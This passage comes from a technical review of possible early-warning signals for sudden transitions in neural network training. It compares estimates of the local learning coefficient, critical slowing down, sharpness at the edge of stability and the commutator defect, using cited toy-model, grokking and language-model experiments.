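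The two are equal at n = 601, the critical sample size. When Chen and colleagues drew samples from the posterior, they found the switch between 600 and 700 data points, close to the prediction. Without the constants, the formula would put the switch at about 445. The formula is an approximation for large n, and Chen and colleagues caution against reading much into its agreement with the posterior samples when n is below about 400.

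On this account, the LLC does not change before the loss does. The switch from pentagon to hexagon is fairly gradual, with the formula giving odds of ten to one for the pentagon at about 470 data points and ten to one for the hexagon at about 730. Throughout the switch, if the hexagon has a share q of the probability and the pentagon has the rest, the average loss has completed a share q of its fall and the average LLC has completed the same share of its rise.

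This theory also describes how the preferred solution changes with the amount of data, n, not with the training step. Training on a fixed dataset leaves n unchanged, so neither solution's free energy changes during the run, and the formula can't be used to predict when the network should move between them. Chen and colleagues trained their networks on 1,000 data points. At that n, the formula favours the hexagon over the pentagon by about 1,700 to one, yet the networks never moved from the pentagon to the hexagon during training. They write that transitions in the posterior and transitions in training are not necessarily related, because two solutions may be far apart or separated by a high ridge in the loss.

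They propose a weaker link, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. It holds that whenever training moves from one solution to another, the posterior would make the same switch at some amount of data. Their calculations support this for six of the eight kinds of transition they observed and are inconclusive for the other two. If the hypothesis is right, it restricts which transitions can happen but doesn't predict when they will happen.

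The distinction is less clear for language models, because they are usually trained on fresh text at every step, so the amount of data grows during training. Even so, the training step is not equivalent to n, because gradient descent moves a single set of weights locally and cannot jump to a distant region just because that region has become more probable. Hoogland and colleagues use the Bayesian process to motivate dividing training into stages, but they say the general connection between that process and training remains to be understood.

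The two accounts differ most clearly on grokking. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) separate which solution the posterior prefers from when training reaches it. The memorising solution and the general one both fit the training data almost perfectly, so their loss terms nearly cancel and the solution with the lower LLC has the lower free energy. On this view, the LLC should fall when a network groks, whereas it rises at each loss drop in the toy model. Anyone using the LLC as an alarm would therefore need to know whether to watch for a rise or a fall.

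Even the direction of the LLC's change is not certain. For a network with 1,024 hidden units learning addition modulo 53, the paper's formula for memorisation gives an LLC of at most 27,136, and its generic formula for the trained solution gives 80,896. Taken at face value, these figures mean the LLC should rise. They are not directly comparable, since the memorisation formula treats the first layer as frozen, and a solution that uses fewer units would have a lower LLC. The evidence for a fall comes from the paper's measurements, in which the estimated LLC peaks and then declines, with the peak coming before held-out accuracy rises.

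If the LLC moves first, that must therefore be because of how training moves through the landscape. In grokking, the local geometry could plausibly change before held-out accuracy does if the network drifts across a region of low training loss towards simpler solutions. The theory is harder to apply to escape from a saddle, because the LLC is defined only at a local minimum. In the two-weight model, the LLC is 1/2 at the end of training, where the solutions form a trough, but it is undefined near the origin, where the plateau occurs. Researchers can still run the estimator there, but the theory doesn't predict the result.

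### Slower recovery near a tipping point

Ecologists and climate scientists have their own theory of early warning. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) reviews evidence that very different systems show similar warning signs as they approach a tipping point, where a small change in conditions causes a large shift. For example, an overharvested fish population may decline gradually until a slight increase in fishing makes it collapse.

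The main symptom of an approaching tipping point is critical slowing down. A stable system returns to its resting state after a small disturbance. As it nears the tipping point, the force that pulls it back weakens, so it returns more slowly. At the tipping point, the rate of recovery reaches zero.

Nobody needs to disturb the system deliberately to detect this, because most real systems are constantly subject to small random shocks. Let y be the distance from the resting state. In the simplest model, a fraction φ of this distance remains at the next measurement, and a new shock is added:

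next y = φ × y + shock

The fraction φ is also the autocorrelation, the correlation between one measurement and the next. Once the fluctuations have settled down, the variance V must satisfy V = φ²V + σ², where σ² is the variance of the shocks. For shocks of variance 1, this gives

V = 1 ÷ (1 − φ²)

The variance is 1.33 when φ is 0.5, 5.26 when it is 0.9, and 50.3 when it is 0.99. Slower recovery therefore raises both the autocorrelation and the variance. Scheffer and colleagues show this in a simulated fish population, where the autocorrelation rises from 0.76 to 0.90 and the standard deviation from 0.016 to 0.091 as harvesting increases.

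The same calculation applies to a network that has settled near a minimum, where random batches of data provide the shocks. In a direction with curvature h, a gradient step at learning rate η leaves a fraction 1 − ηh of any displacement. If the minimum flattened in that direction, this fraction would approach 1, and the weights would move further from the minimum and return more slowly.

Changing the learning rate can produce part of this pattern even when the landscape stays the same. If ηh is 0.5, halving the learning rate raises φ from 0.5 to 0.75, but it also halves the size of the shocks, so the variance falls from 1.33 to 0.57. A monitor would therefore raise a false alarm if it tracked only autocorrelation, but not if it also required the variance to rise. Scheffer and colleagues warn more generally that an unrelated trend in a system or its surroundings can produce false positives.

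The theory has limits even in the systems it was developed to describe. A rare, large shock can knock a system into a different state while it is still far from any tipping point, with no gradual loss of stability to detect beforehand. In training, an unusual batch could do this by pushing the weights over a ridge in the loss landscape. A sudden, permanent change in conditions, such as a switch to different training data, would also give no warning. Even when a warning signal reflects a real loss of stability, the timing of the shift is uncertain, because shocks often trigger it before the tipping point. Scheffer and colleagues cite an analysis that found rising autocorrelation before all eight of the abrupt climate changes it examined, but every record ended in a transition, so we can't tell from them how often autocorrelation rises without one.

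Escape from a saddle poses a more basic problem, because the network is not losing a stable state. In the two-weight model, a displacement along the escape direction grows from the start, so there is no recovery to slow down. The network does recover from a small difference between a and b, which shrinks at the rate s − p, and this recovery slows as p grows. But s − p is the square root of twice the loss, so the recovery slows only as the loss falls and gives no advance warning.

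Critical slowing down could still occur in training if some weights drifted slowly while the others settled quickly around them. The slow weights would then act like the rising harvest in the fish population. Weight decay might cause such a drift by gradually shrinking the weights of a network that has memorised its data, until the memorising solution is no longer stable. To show this for a particular transition, a researcher would need evidence that the network was stable before the drop and that it recovered more and more slowly from small disturbances while the loss was still flat.

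## Estimating the local learning coefficient along a run, and when it moves

The LLC describes how fast a volume shrinks, but nobody can measure that volume directly in a network with thousands of weights, so an LLC curve from a training run is a series of estimates. The curve can move because the weights have become more or less degenerate, or because something else has affected the estimator.

### From a volume to an estimate

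For small ε, the full formula for the volume of nearby weights with loss within ε of the minimum is

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ × (ln 1/ε)^(m − 1)

where λ is the LLC, c is a constant and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. When m is 1, the logarithm disappears and the volume follows a simple power law.

Chen and colleagues and Hoogland and colleagues both use an estimator that Edmund Lau and co-workers devised. It replaces the volume with random sampling. The sampler starts at the weights w* from a checkpoint, wanders around them under random noise, and records the loss at each point it visits. The estimate is

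estimated LLC = nβ × (mean loss of the samples − loss at w*)

where n is the number of data points and β, the inverse temperature, sets how strongly the sampler prefers low losses.

This works because of the power law. If V(ε) grows as ε^λ, the density of weights whose loss exceeds the minimum by e is proportional to e^(λ − 1). The sampler visits each such weight with a probability proportional to exp(−nβe). Multiplying the two gives a gamma distribution for e with mean λ/(nβ), so multiplying the mean excess loss by nβ recovers λ. Around a more degenerate solution, the sampler has more room to move without raising the loss, so the estimate is lower.

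To generate the samples, researchers use stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics, which resembles ordinary training with added noise. Each step is

new w = w − (ε ÷ 2) × [nβ × gradient + γ × (w − w*)] + noise

Here ε is the step size, not the loss tolerance it stood for earlier, and the noise has variance ε in every direction. The gradient moves the sampler towards lower loss, while the term with γ, the localisation strength, pulls it back towards the checkpoint. A sequence of these steps is called a chain, and researchers average over several chains.

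The sampler's noise has to be large enough for the chain to explore the region around a solution but small enough to keep it there. In the toy model of superposition, with 1,000 data points and the usual β of 1 ÷ ln n, nβ is 145, so the pentagon's LLC of 7 corresponds to a mean excess loss of 7 ÷ 145, or 0.048. The hexagon's loss is only 0.021 below the pentagon's. The mean excess loss from sampling is therefore larger than the difference in loss between these neighbouring solutions, so a chain could plausibly stray from one to the other.

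### Settings that fail

Hoogland and colleagues describe three common failures. If the gradient term is too large, the chain becomes numerically unstable and the estimate explodes. If the step size is too small, the chain ends before it has explored the region, while the estimate is still changing. If the localisation is too weak, the chain escapes to weights with a lower loss. They diagnose these problems by plotting the running estimate against the number of sampling steps. The estimate levels off when the chain is healthy and turns downwards when the chain is escaping.

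If a chain escapes to a lower-loss solution during sampling, the LLC estimate can be negative, which is impossible for a true LLC. In the toy model, Chen and colleagues found that chains started at high-loss solutions sometimes escaped. To avoid this problem when estimating the LLC of a known solution, they chose a separate step size, from 0.0000005 to 0.00005, for each group of solutions with similar losses. They also discarded any chain in which more than 5 per cent of the samples had a lower loss than the starting solution.

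They could not do this along a training run, because they could not predict which solution training would visit next. They used a step size of 0.001 throughout and accepted some negative estimates. Anyone monitoring a new run would face the same problem. Hoogland and colleagues searched for settings at the final checkpoints, then checked them on some earlier ones, because settings that work at the end of training may fail near the start. This is reasonable for a completed run, but during a live run there is no final checkpoint to tune on.

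The default β also causes trouble with large datasets, because nβ grows with n and the step size has to shrink to keep the chain stable. The gradient then overwhelms the noise, so the chain needs larger batches and more steps. Hoogland and colleagues avoid this problem by replacing n with the sampling batch size. For their language model, with batches of 100, nβ is 100 ÷ ln 100, or 21.7.

They also reuse the same random noise at every checkpoint. Estimates at neighbouring checkpoints then share much of their sampling error, which smooths the curve over training and makes changes between those checkpoints easier to see. A smooth curve therefore doesn't show that each estimate is precise. In their regression experiment, the standard deviation between estimates with different random seeds averaged 4.2 over training.

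Computing time limits how often researchers can repeat the measurement. For the two-layer language model, each checkpoint took 20 chains of 200 steps, or 4,000 sampling steps, and the whole curve took about 200 hours on one A100 graphics processor. For additional runs, Hoogland and colleagues used fewer chains and reduced the time to about two hours per run on a TPU, another specialised processor.

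### How localisation changes what the estimate measures

Strong localisation prevents escapes but makes the estimate depend on curvature. Suppose that the loss near w* is a bowl with curvature h in one direction. This direction adds 1/2 to the exact LLC, however steep or shallow the bowl is. Hoogland and colleagues stress this point, and warn against thinking of the LLC as the breadth of a basin. But the localised sampler spreads with variance 1 ÷ (nβh + γ), so the direction adds only

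1/2 × nβh ÷ (nβh + γ)

to the estimate. A direction counts almost fully if its curvature is well above γ ÷ nβ. If its curvature is well below this value, its contribution is nearly proportional to h. When most directions are that flat, the estimate behaves like a multiple of the Hessian trace, the sum of the curvatures in all directions.

The settings in the published experiments put this dividing line in very different places.

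| Experiment | nβ | γ | Curvature at which a direction counts half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy model of superposition | 145 | 1 | 0.007 |
| In-context regression | 67 | 67 | 1 |
| Two-layer language model | 21.7 | 100 | 4.6 |

A direction with curvature 0.1 adds 0.47 to the estimate in the toy model, close to its true share of 0.5, but one with the same curvature adds only 0.01 in the language model. The paper also lists a γ of 200 for the language model, which would double the last figure in the table. The language model's exact LLC is unknown, so researchers can't correct for the shortfall. They can only compare estimates made with the same settings, and even then a change in the estimate might reflect curvature.

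### Away from a minimum

The LLC is defined at a local minimum, but most checkpoints are not at one. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge this and report that strong localisation still gives stable estimates throughout training. They describe explaining why as an open problem, and suggest that the estimator may in effect measure the LLC of a different landscape, one in which the current weights are at a stationary point.

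A simple calculation shows one thing the estimator responds to when the loss is sloping. If the gradient along a direction is g, the samples drift downhill, and the estimate for that direction changes by

−(nβ)² × g² × (γ + nβh ÷ 2) ÷ (γ + nβh)²

The slope term is negative while the chain stays localised, so the estimated LLC can fall because the weights have become more degenerate or just because the slope has become steeper. Under gradient flow, the squared length of the gradient equals the rate at which the loss falls, so the slope term contains information already in the loss curve.

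The two-weight network shows how this could make the estimate move before the loss does. Its loss is (1 − ab)² ÷ 2, and both weights start at 0.01. If we use the language model's settings of nβ = 21.7 and γ = 100 and treat the loss around each point as quadratic, the estimate starts at −0.05, falls to −1.40, and then rises to 0.15 at the end of training, where the true LLC is 1/2. The estimate completes a tenth of its fall at t = 2.34, and the loss completes a tenth of its drop at t = 3.15.

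That is a lead fraction of 26 per cent at the onset, almost all of it from the slope. The estimate reaches its lowest point at t = 4.06, close to the midpoint of the loss drop at t = 4.16. A researcher who saw only the LLC curve might conclude that the network had simplified before it learned, although the LLC isn't defined at the saddle where this run starts. Recording the length of the gradient at each checkpoint would help to rule out the slope as the cause of such a lead.

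### Jumps in the toy model of superposition

The toy model should be the best place to test whether the LLC moves first, because researchers know what each plateau consists of. Most of the solutions that Chen and colleagues observed on plateaus are variations on a square, in which four features have arrows pointing to the corners and the other two have none. The variations differ in their biases, the constants that the network adds to its outputs.

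An unused feature can have a positive bias of 1/12, the feature's average value, which the network then always outputs for it. This fixes the bias at one value and raises the LLC slightly. A corner can instead have a large negative bias that makes its output always zero, which Chen and colleagues call a dead neuron. A dead corner lowers the LLC because its arrow can change without affecting the loss. The estimated LLCs of the square solutions range from 0, when all four corners are dead, to about 6.2.

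In the run that Chen and colleagues present as typical, the network starts near a square with one dead corner and two unused features at their average value. It then moves to a square with four working corners and one feature at its average value, and finally to a pentagon. Separate measurements of these solutions gave LLCs of 4.1, 5.8 and 7.7, with standard deviations across chains of 0.65, 1.53 and 0.85. The pentagon's estimate is somewhat above its exact value of 7. The loss falls and the LLC rises at each transition, a pattern the paper calls "opposing staircases".

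Neighbouring plateaus have different LLCs, so the estimate has to change around each drop in the loss. To anticipate the drop, it would have to change first. Chen and colleagues report only that the two changes accompany each other. They do not say when each change happens or claim that either comes first.

Their measurements could not have revealed a short lead. The networks trained for 4,500 epochs of 50 steps each. The researchers estimated the LLC every 30 epochs, or 1,500 steps, and smoothed the estimates over a window of six measurements. If this window was centred, the smoothed curve would start to rise two or three measurements (60 to 90 epochs) before a sudden jump, so an apparent lead of this size could come from the smoothing.

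A co-author of *Towards Developmental Interpretability* had cited the toy model as a case where the LLC seemed to show earlier that a transition was under way. The published experiment does not establish this. A lead could exist at a finer resolution or in unpublished plots, but the written results describe changes that happen together.

The negative estimates might give early warning of a loss drop. A chain that escapes has followed a route to lower loss that ordinary training has not taken. In principle, repeated escapes could indicate that a better solution is reachable. But they would not show when training will reach it, because the sampler uses noise that training lacks. A chain may also escape to a solution that training never reaches.

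In a second experiment, 400 training runs started from points drawn from the Bayesian posterior at n = 100. The runs again spent long periods at losses matching those of the known solutions, and the solutions with lower losses had higher estimated LLCs. This is further evidence that loss and LLC are linked, but it does not show which changes first.

The paper also gives no way to estimate a false-alarm rate, because its plots of individual runs, which come from 30 seeds, show only the runs that had a transition.

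### A fall before induction heads

The language model of Hoogland and colleagues, which has two attention layers, is more promising because its induction heads form over thousands of steps, slowly enough that a lead could be measured. The researchers divided its training into five stages, with boundaries at steps 900, 6,500, 8,500 and 17,000, and found clear changes in the first four.

| Steps | What the model learned or built |
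|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | Predicting the next token from the current one |
| 900 to 6,500 | Common sequences of three or four tokens, and use of position in the text |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Previous-token heads begin their main rise, while the LLC falls |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads form and in-context learning improves |

The LLC therefore starts to fall 2,000 steps before the stage in which induction heads form, and 10,500 steps before that stage ends. The lead fraction would be 24 per cent if measured to the start of the stage (step 8,500) and 62 per cent if measured to its end (step 17,000).

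However, neither figure uses an independent date for induction. Steps 8,500 and 17,000 are boundaries in the LLC curve, and the paper describes the induction score as rising between them, which doesn't date the rise's onset or midpoint. To calculate a lead properly, a researcher would have to date the rise from the induction score's own curve.

The circuit also started to form before the LLC fell. Hoogland and colleagues used a composition score to measure how well the weights of the previous-token heads and the induction heads fit together. The heads that later formed the circuit began to compose between steps 900 and 6,500, before the researchers could measure any change in the model's outputs or attention patterns that they linked to induction. Some first-layer heads also started attending more to the previous token in the same stage.

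The fall in the LLC thus comes after the first signs of the circuit but before in-context learning, so it may be an early sign of the behaviour but not of the circuit. The composition score is an earlier sign, but a researcher has to know which heads to compare, and Hoogland and colleagues identified them from the completed circuit.

They claim that the change in degeneracy coincides with the change in structure, but they do not claim that it forecasts that change or establish that it causes it. They suggest only that the fall in the coefficient may be related to interactions between heads.

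### Boundaries found after the run

To locate the boundaries, Hoogland and colleagues used a Gaussian process to fit a smooth curve to the LLC estimates, then looked for points where the curve's slope with respect to the logarithm of the training step was zero.

Using log time does not change where the slope is exactly zero, because the slope in log time is the ordinary slope multiplied by the step number. But at some boundaries the curve is only nearly level, and for these the researchers accept a slope below a set tolerance. In log time, a given change per step counts about 19 times as much at step 17,000 as at step 900, so a stretch that counts as level on one scale may not on the other. The result also depends on the tolerance, the smoothing and the spacing of checkpoints, as the paper acknowledges.

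With these choices fixed, the procedure runs without human judgement, but it still needs the later part of the curve. At step 6,500, the LLC had only stopped rising, so a monitor would have had to wait for a fall larger than the noise. If confirming the fall took the full 2,000 steps of decline, the alarm would have come at step 8,500, just as the induction stage began.

Five training runs with different seeds all showed the first four stages. In three of them, the last stage split into further parts. The paper does not test whether models learn induction earlier in runs where the LLC falls earlier.

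### The one-layer model also shows a fall

Hoogland and colleagues also trained a one-layer version of the language model, which cannot build induction heads. Its estimated LLC still fell between steps 400 and 900, so a fall in the estimate is not specific to induction heads.

At step 900, the one-layer model matched the statistics of token pairs most closely, began to use position, and suddenly improved on common longer sequences. The two-layer model changed in the same ways at the same step. The researchers note that the LLC falls before a visible bump in the loss, as it does in the two-layer model between steps 6,500 and 8,500.

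This is the paper's clearest statement that the LLC moves before the loss, but it also shows that such a signal is hard to interpret. In the one-layer model, a fall in the LLC would have been a false alarm for induction heads, though it might have correctly warned of some unspecified change in how the model predicts text, since it began 500 steps before the changes at step 900. Two examples found after training cannot show how often such falls are followed by no change, and Hoogland and colleagues say they did not investigate the one-layer fall closely.

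The refined LLC might reduce this ambiguity. It measures degeneracy for one part of the network, such as a single attention head, or on a chosen type of data. A change in only the heads that later form an induction circuit would be easier to interpret than a fall in the LLC of the whole model. But choosing the head or data in advance requires some idea of what to look for.

### In-context regression

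The second network that Hoogland and colleagues studied has about 50,000 parameters and learns to fit straight-line relationships from examples in its context. Each context contains several input-output pairs produced by the same hidden rule, followed by a new input whose output the network has to predict. The LLC boundaries fall at steps 1,000, 40,000, 126,000 and 320,000.

During the first 1,000 steps, the network learns to ignore the context and predict the average answer, which is zero. Its predictions come closest to zero slightly after the boundary at step 1,000. It then learns to use the examples in the first half of the next stage, which runs from step 1,000 to step 40,000. Its ability to refine its answer with further examples levels off at around step 23,000, well before that stage ends.

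The LLC boundaries at steps 1,000 and 40,000 are also clearly visible in the loss. Here the LLC might help explain the transitions, but it does not reveal a change that is absent from the loss curve.

After step 40,000, the estimated LLC falls markedly. The network continues to improve on typical inputs but gets worse on unusually large ones, most clearly between about steps 75,000 and 130,000. The LLC starts to fall about 35,000 steps before this period, a lead equal to 47 per cent of the first 75,000 steps. The loss on typical data would give no warning of such a change, so this result would matter if it held up across runs.

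But the network's predictions on extreme inputs had already begun to move closer to the average answer at about step 23,000. Some of its normalisation weights, which scale the signals inside the network, also began to shrink before step 40,000, and many later went to zero. Once one of these weights is zero, other weights can change without affecting the output, so Hoogland and colleagues propose that this shrinkage explains part of the fall in the LLC.

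On that account, the LLC responds to a collapse that has already started. It could still change before the effects on unusual inputs appear, but tracking the normalisation weights might give an earlier warning and would take far less compute. The collapse happened without weight decay or any other explicit regularisation, so networks trained without an explicit penalty can also simplify in this way. The Hessian statistics from this run change differently from the LLC and reveal only one of its four boundaries, which is evidence that the LLC estimates do not merely reproduce the curvature.

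### A peak before grokking

In grokking, the warning would be a fall in the LLC, like the one Cullen and colleagues measured before held-out accuracy rose. They estimated the LLC from the training data alone, so a monitor would not need the held-out answers.

The paper's experiments use a two-layer network that squares the signal at each hidden unit. For p possible numbers and K hidden units, its general formula gives an LLC of K × (3p − 1) ÷ 2, provided the network isn't wide enough to reach a separate upper limit. If only some units contribute to the solution, K counts only those. With p = 53, each contributing unit adds 79 to the LLC. The general solution would therefore have to use fewer than 344 of the network's 1,024 units for its LLC to fall below 27,136, the paper's upper limit for memorisation.

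That comparison is only a rough guide, so the case for a decline rests on the measured fall, which needs checking against simpler explanations.

One explanation is that the size of the weights affects the estimate. In the two-weight network, any pair with ab = 1 gives the correct output, and the true LLC is 1/2 at each of these solutions. But the Hessian trace is a² + b², which is 100.01 when the weights are 10 and 0.1, and 2 when both are 1. Weight decay favours the second pair and could move the network towards it along this set of solutions without changing any prediction.

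With the language model's sampling settings, the estimated LLC would fall from 0.48 to 0.15 along this path, even though the true LLC stays at 0.5. With the toy model's weaker localisation, the estimate would stay close to 0.5. A decline during the plateau before grokking can therefore come from shrinking weights if the localisation is strong relative to the curvature. To test this, researchers could repeat the measurement with weaker localisation, as long as the chains don't escape.

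The calculation also shows when the LLC and the Hessian trace provide separate evidence in grokking. If most directions are too flat to count fully and the training gradient is small, the estimator is nearly proportional to the trace, so the two curves should rise and fall together, and two peaks at the same step would amount to one observation. The curves can diverge when curvature is high. For example, if ten directions double in curvature from 100 to 200, and the dividing line is at 1, the trace rises from 1,000 to 2,000 but the estimated LLC rises only from 4.95 to 4.98.

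In one informal experiment on a small grokking network, the LLC closely followed the held-out loss, even though it was estimated using only the training data. In a repeat of the experiment, the weight norm traced a very similar curve, which makes it harder to attribute the result to degeneracy alone. Neither measure provided a lead over the held-out loss.

### Whether the peak comes first in each run

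Cullen and colleagues write that LLC trajectories "track the onset of generalisation". Showing that the LLC's early peak precedes that onset requires comparing when the two occur within individual runs, because curves averaged over many seeds can suggest that the peak comes first even if it doesn't in any single run.

Suppose that a set of runs grok at steps spread evenly between 2,000 and 10,000, and that in each run accuracy jumps from 0 to 1 at the same step as the LLC drops. The average LLC starts to fall at step 2,000, when the earliest run groks, but average accuracy does not reach 50 per cent until step 6,000. The peak in the average LLC therefore seems to lead the rise in accuracy by 4,000 steps, although the two change at the same step in every run.

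The mistake can even reverse the apparent order of the two changes. If the LLC drops 500 steps after accuracy jumps in every run, the average LLC begins to fall at step 2,500, which is 3,500 steps before average accuracy reaches 50 per cent. Comparing the midpoints of both average curves, rather than the onset of one with the midpoint of the other, would recover the correct 500-step lag here. The safest approach is to calculate a lead for each seed and report the distribution of leads.

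A peak also has to be recognised during training, before the rest of the curve is available. An alarm might fire when the LLC falls a set percentage below its highest value so far. That rule would need testing on runs that memorise but never generalise. If weight decay or continued fitting lowers the estimate in those runs too, the peak would show that the network has finished memorising, not that it is about to grok.

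Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, trained a four-layer transformer with eight heads per layer on arithmetic modulo 97 and compared the LLC with a measure that takes much less compute. This measure is the standard deviation, across heads, of the entropy of each head's attention weights, and it shows how differently the heads spread their attention. A head's entropy is low when it concentrates on one position and high when it spreads attention evenly.

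Verma measured this spread and the LLC at the same 11 checkpoints, from epoch 100 to epoch 20,000. The correlation was 0.46, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.20 to 0.82, which is consistent with anything from no relationship to a strong one. Neighbouring checkpoints from a single run are not independent, so the true uncertainty may be greater than this.

The comparison can't show which measure moves first, because it correlates the two at the same checkpoints, and those checkpoints cover a period much longer than the transition. In Verma's experiments, the time to grokking fell from 1,090 to 83 epochs as weight decay rose from 0.1 to 2.0.

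The difference in computation is easier to establish. Each LLC estimate in the comparison used three chains of 200 draws. Verma's attention measures use weights the network already computes, and taking them every ten steps added about 3 per cent to the training time. They can therefore show when a change happens far more precisely than an LLC curve with 11 points, but they apply only to networks with attention heads.

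## Sharpness and other curvature signals

Researchers can measure curvature more often than the LLC, because estimating sharpness or the Hessian trace may take only tens of gradient computations, while estimating the LLC takes thousands of sampling steps. More frequent measurements can detect a signal that changes only shortly before the loss drops or new behaviour appears. However, the learning rate also strongly affects sharpness, and the commutator defect depends on gradient size as well as curvature.

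### Estimating sharpness and the trace

Nobody writes out the full Hessian of a large network. Even a transformer with 290,000 weights, tiny by current standards, has a Hessian with 84 billion entries. But multiplying the Hessian by a vector v takes only two gradients, one at the current weights w and one a tiny distance ε away in the direction of v:

Hessian × v ≈ [gradient at (w + εv) − gradient at w] ÷ ε

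Power iteration uses this product to find the sharpness. It starts with a random direction, multiplies it by the Hessian, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. Each multiplication stretches the vector most along the most curved direction. If the eigenvalues are 20 and 1 and the vector starts with equal parts of both directions, the ratio is 20 to 1 after one multiplication and 8,000 to 1 after three. The amount of stretching then gives the largest eigenvalue.

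The method finds the eigenvalue furthest from zero, which may be negative, and it is slow when two eigenvalues are about equally far from zero. This happens on the plateau of the two-weight network, where the eigenvalues start at 0.9999 and −0.9997, so each multiplication increases the vector's component in the right direction by only 0.02 per cent relative to the other component. Adding each vector to its own product at every step fixes this, because it raises both eigenvalues by 1, to 1.9999 and 0.0003.

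Researchers estimate the trace by drawing a vector v whose entries are +1 or −1 at random, computing v · (Hessian × v), and averaging over many such vectors. At the end of training, all four entries of the two-weight network's Hessian are 1. The vector (1, 1) gives 4 and (1, −1) gives 0, so the average is 2, which is the trace. With 100 random vectors, the standard error would be 0.2. A small rise in an estimated trace may therefore be noise, especially if the estimate uses only part of the training data.

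### The ceiling at 2 divided by the learning rate

On a quadratic loss with curvature h, a gradient step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηh. If h is greater than 2/η, this factor is below −1, so each step overshoots the minimum and ends further away. With a curvature of 20, the weights converge at a learning rate of 0.09, where the factor is −0.8, but diverge at 0.11, where it is −1.2.

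In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found that sharpness usually rises to this limit and stays there during full-batch gradient descent, which computes each step from all the training data. In one experiment, they trained a small network on 5,000 images at a learning rate of 0.01, so the limit was 200. Sharpness rose to 200, and the weights then began to swing back and forth along the most curved direction. About 215 steps later the loss spiked, but training did not diverge. The loss kept falling unevenly while sharpness hovered at or just above 200.

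This rise in sharpness is called progressive sharpening, and the state that follows is called the edge of stability. Sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6 in an image network trained with extremely small steps, which kept it from reaching the limit.

The two-weight network shows one way in which overshooting can hold sharpness down. Any pair of weights with ab = 1 solves the task, and the sharpness there is a² + b², so unequal weights make a sharper solution. If r is the remaining error, 1 − ab, each gradient step multiplies the imbalance a² − b² by exactly

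1 − η²r²

Near the solution a = 2, b = 0.5, sharpness is 4.25. At a learning rate of 0.5 the limit is 4, so the weights start to oscillate around the solution. The oscillation keeps r away from zero, which shrinks the imbalance until sharpness falls below 4 and the weights can settle.

Later work has refined this picture but has not settled why sharpness rises. According to *Self-Stabilization* (2022), a step in a direction that lowers the loss usually also raises the sharpness. *Understanding Gradient Descent on Edge of Stability in Deep Learning* (2022) notes that sharpness can stay noticeably above the 2/η threshold and even decline slightly. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) derives this threshold from a single function of two consecutive positions in training. According to *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026), sharpness rises only if it starts below the level at which it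 would stabilise and the effective learning rate allows it to increase.

The limit depends on the training method. Standard momentum, which carries a share β of each step over into the next, raises it to (2 + 2β)/η. With η = 0.01 and β = 0.9, the limit rises from 200 to 380, while a variant called Nesterov momentum lowers it to about 136. When each step uses a small random batch of data, sharpness does not level off at any fixed value, but Cohen and colleagues cite earlier findings that large steps and small batches keep it lower.

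### How the ceiling can hide or imitate a warning

An alarm for a tenfold rise in sharpness could depend more on the learning rate than on what the network is learning. If sharpness starts at 6.3, as in the image network, the alarm fires at 63. The ceiling on sharpness is 200 at a learning rate of 0.01, so the alarm can fire, but it is only 40 at a learning rate of 0.05, so the alarm probably never will, even if the network is about to gain a new ability. Once sharpness reaches the ceiling, measuring it doesn't reveal any further pressure towards higher curvature.

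Lowering the learning rate can also cause a rise in sharpness that looks like a precursor. Cohen and colleagues trained a network until its sharpness levelled off at 200, then cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 at step 6,000. Sharpness immediately began rising again and levelled off at the new limit of 300. Many training schedules lower the learning rate over time, so if a transition happened to follow such a cut, the rise in sharpness could be mistaken for a sign that the transition was coming.

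Sharpness reached 200 before the loss spiked, so curvature did change before the loss. But this rise in sharpness signals instability and has no obvious connection to a new ability. A researcher who counted every sudden movement of the loss as a transition would count cases like this as sharpness anticipating a transition.

A fall in sharpness is also ambiguous. With cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers and language models use, sharpness typically drops late in training because the network becomes more confident. For a choice between two answers, the curvature of the loss with respect to the difference between their logits is p(1 − p), where p is the probability the network gives the right answer. This is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. During the plateau after a network memorises its training data, sharpness can therefore fall just because the network grows more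 confident, whether or not grokking follows.

### Hessian statistics in the regression run

Hoogland and colleagues used 1,024 samples to estimate the Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalues in their in-context regression run. These statistics revealed only one of the four LLC boundaries.

The LLC and the curvature moved together for part of the run. Both rose early in the second LLC stage, which began at step 1,000. Around step 20,000 the curvature began to fall, while the LLC kept rising until step 40,000. Both then fell until about step 120,000, when the curvature began to rise again. Hoogland and colleagues attribute the difference to the nearly flat directions, which affect the LLC but have little effect on the Hessian statistics.

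The missed boundaries are only weak evidence that curvature fails to reflect changes in what the network can do, because those boundaries come from the LLC curve. Curvature turned down at around step 20,000, close to two changes in behaviour at about step 23,000, when the network stopped getting better at using further examples and its predictions on extreme inputs began to shrink. That would be a lead of 3,000 steps, or 13 per cent, but both dates are approximate and come from a completed run, so the lead may not be real.

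Hoogland and colleagues also write that the compute needed to estimate the LLC grows roughly linearly with the number of weights, whereas the compute needed for the full Hessian grows with the square of that number. Sharpness and the trace can be estimated from Hessian-vector products alone, so the comparison doesn't apply to them.

### The commutator defect

The strongest claims for a curvature signal concern the commutator defect. For two batches A and B, with gradients g_A and g_B, the two orders of training end at

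w_AB = w − η g_A(w) − η g_B(w − η g_A(w))

w_BA = w − η g_B(w) − η g_A(w − η g_B(w))

and the defect is

defect = |w_AB − w_BA| ÷ (|η g_A| × |η g_B|)

Here the bars mean the length of a vector, and η is a small test step of 0.001, which can differ from the run's learning rate. Measuring one pair of batches takes four gradient computations. In the experiments on SCAN and Dyck, Xu took the median over five pairs and repeated this every 100 to 500 steps. If the batches are as large as those used for training, this adds 4 to 20 per cent to the training computation.

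As described earlier, the alarm fires when the defect exceeds both 20 and ten times its early baseline.

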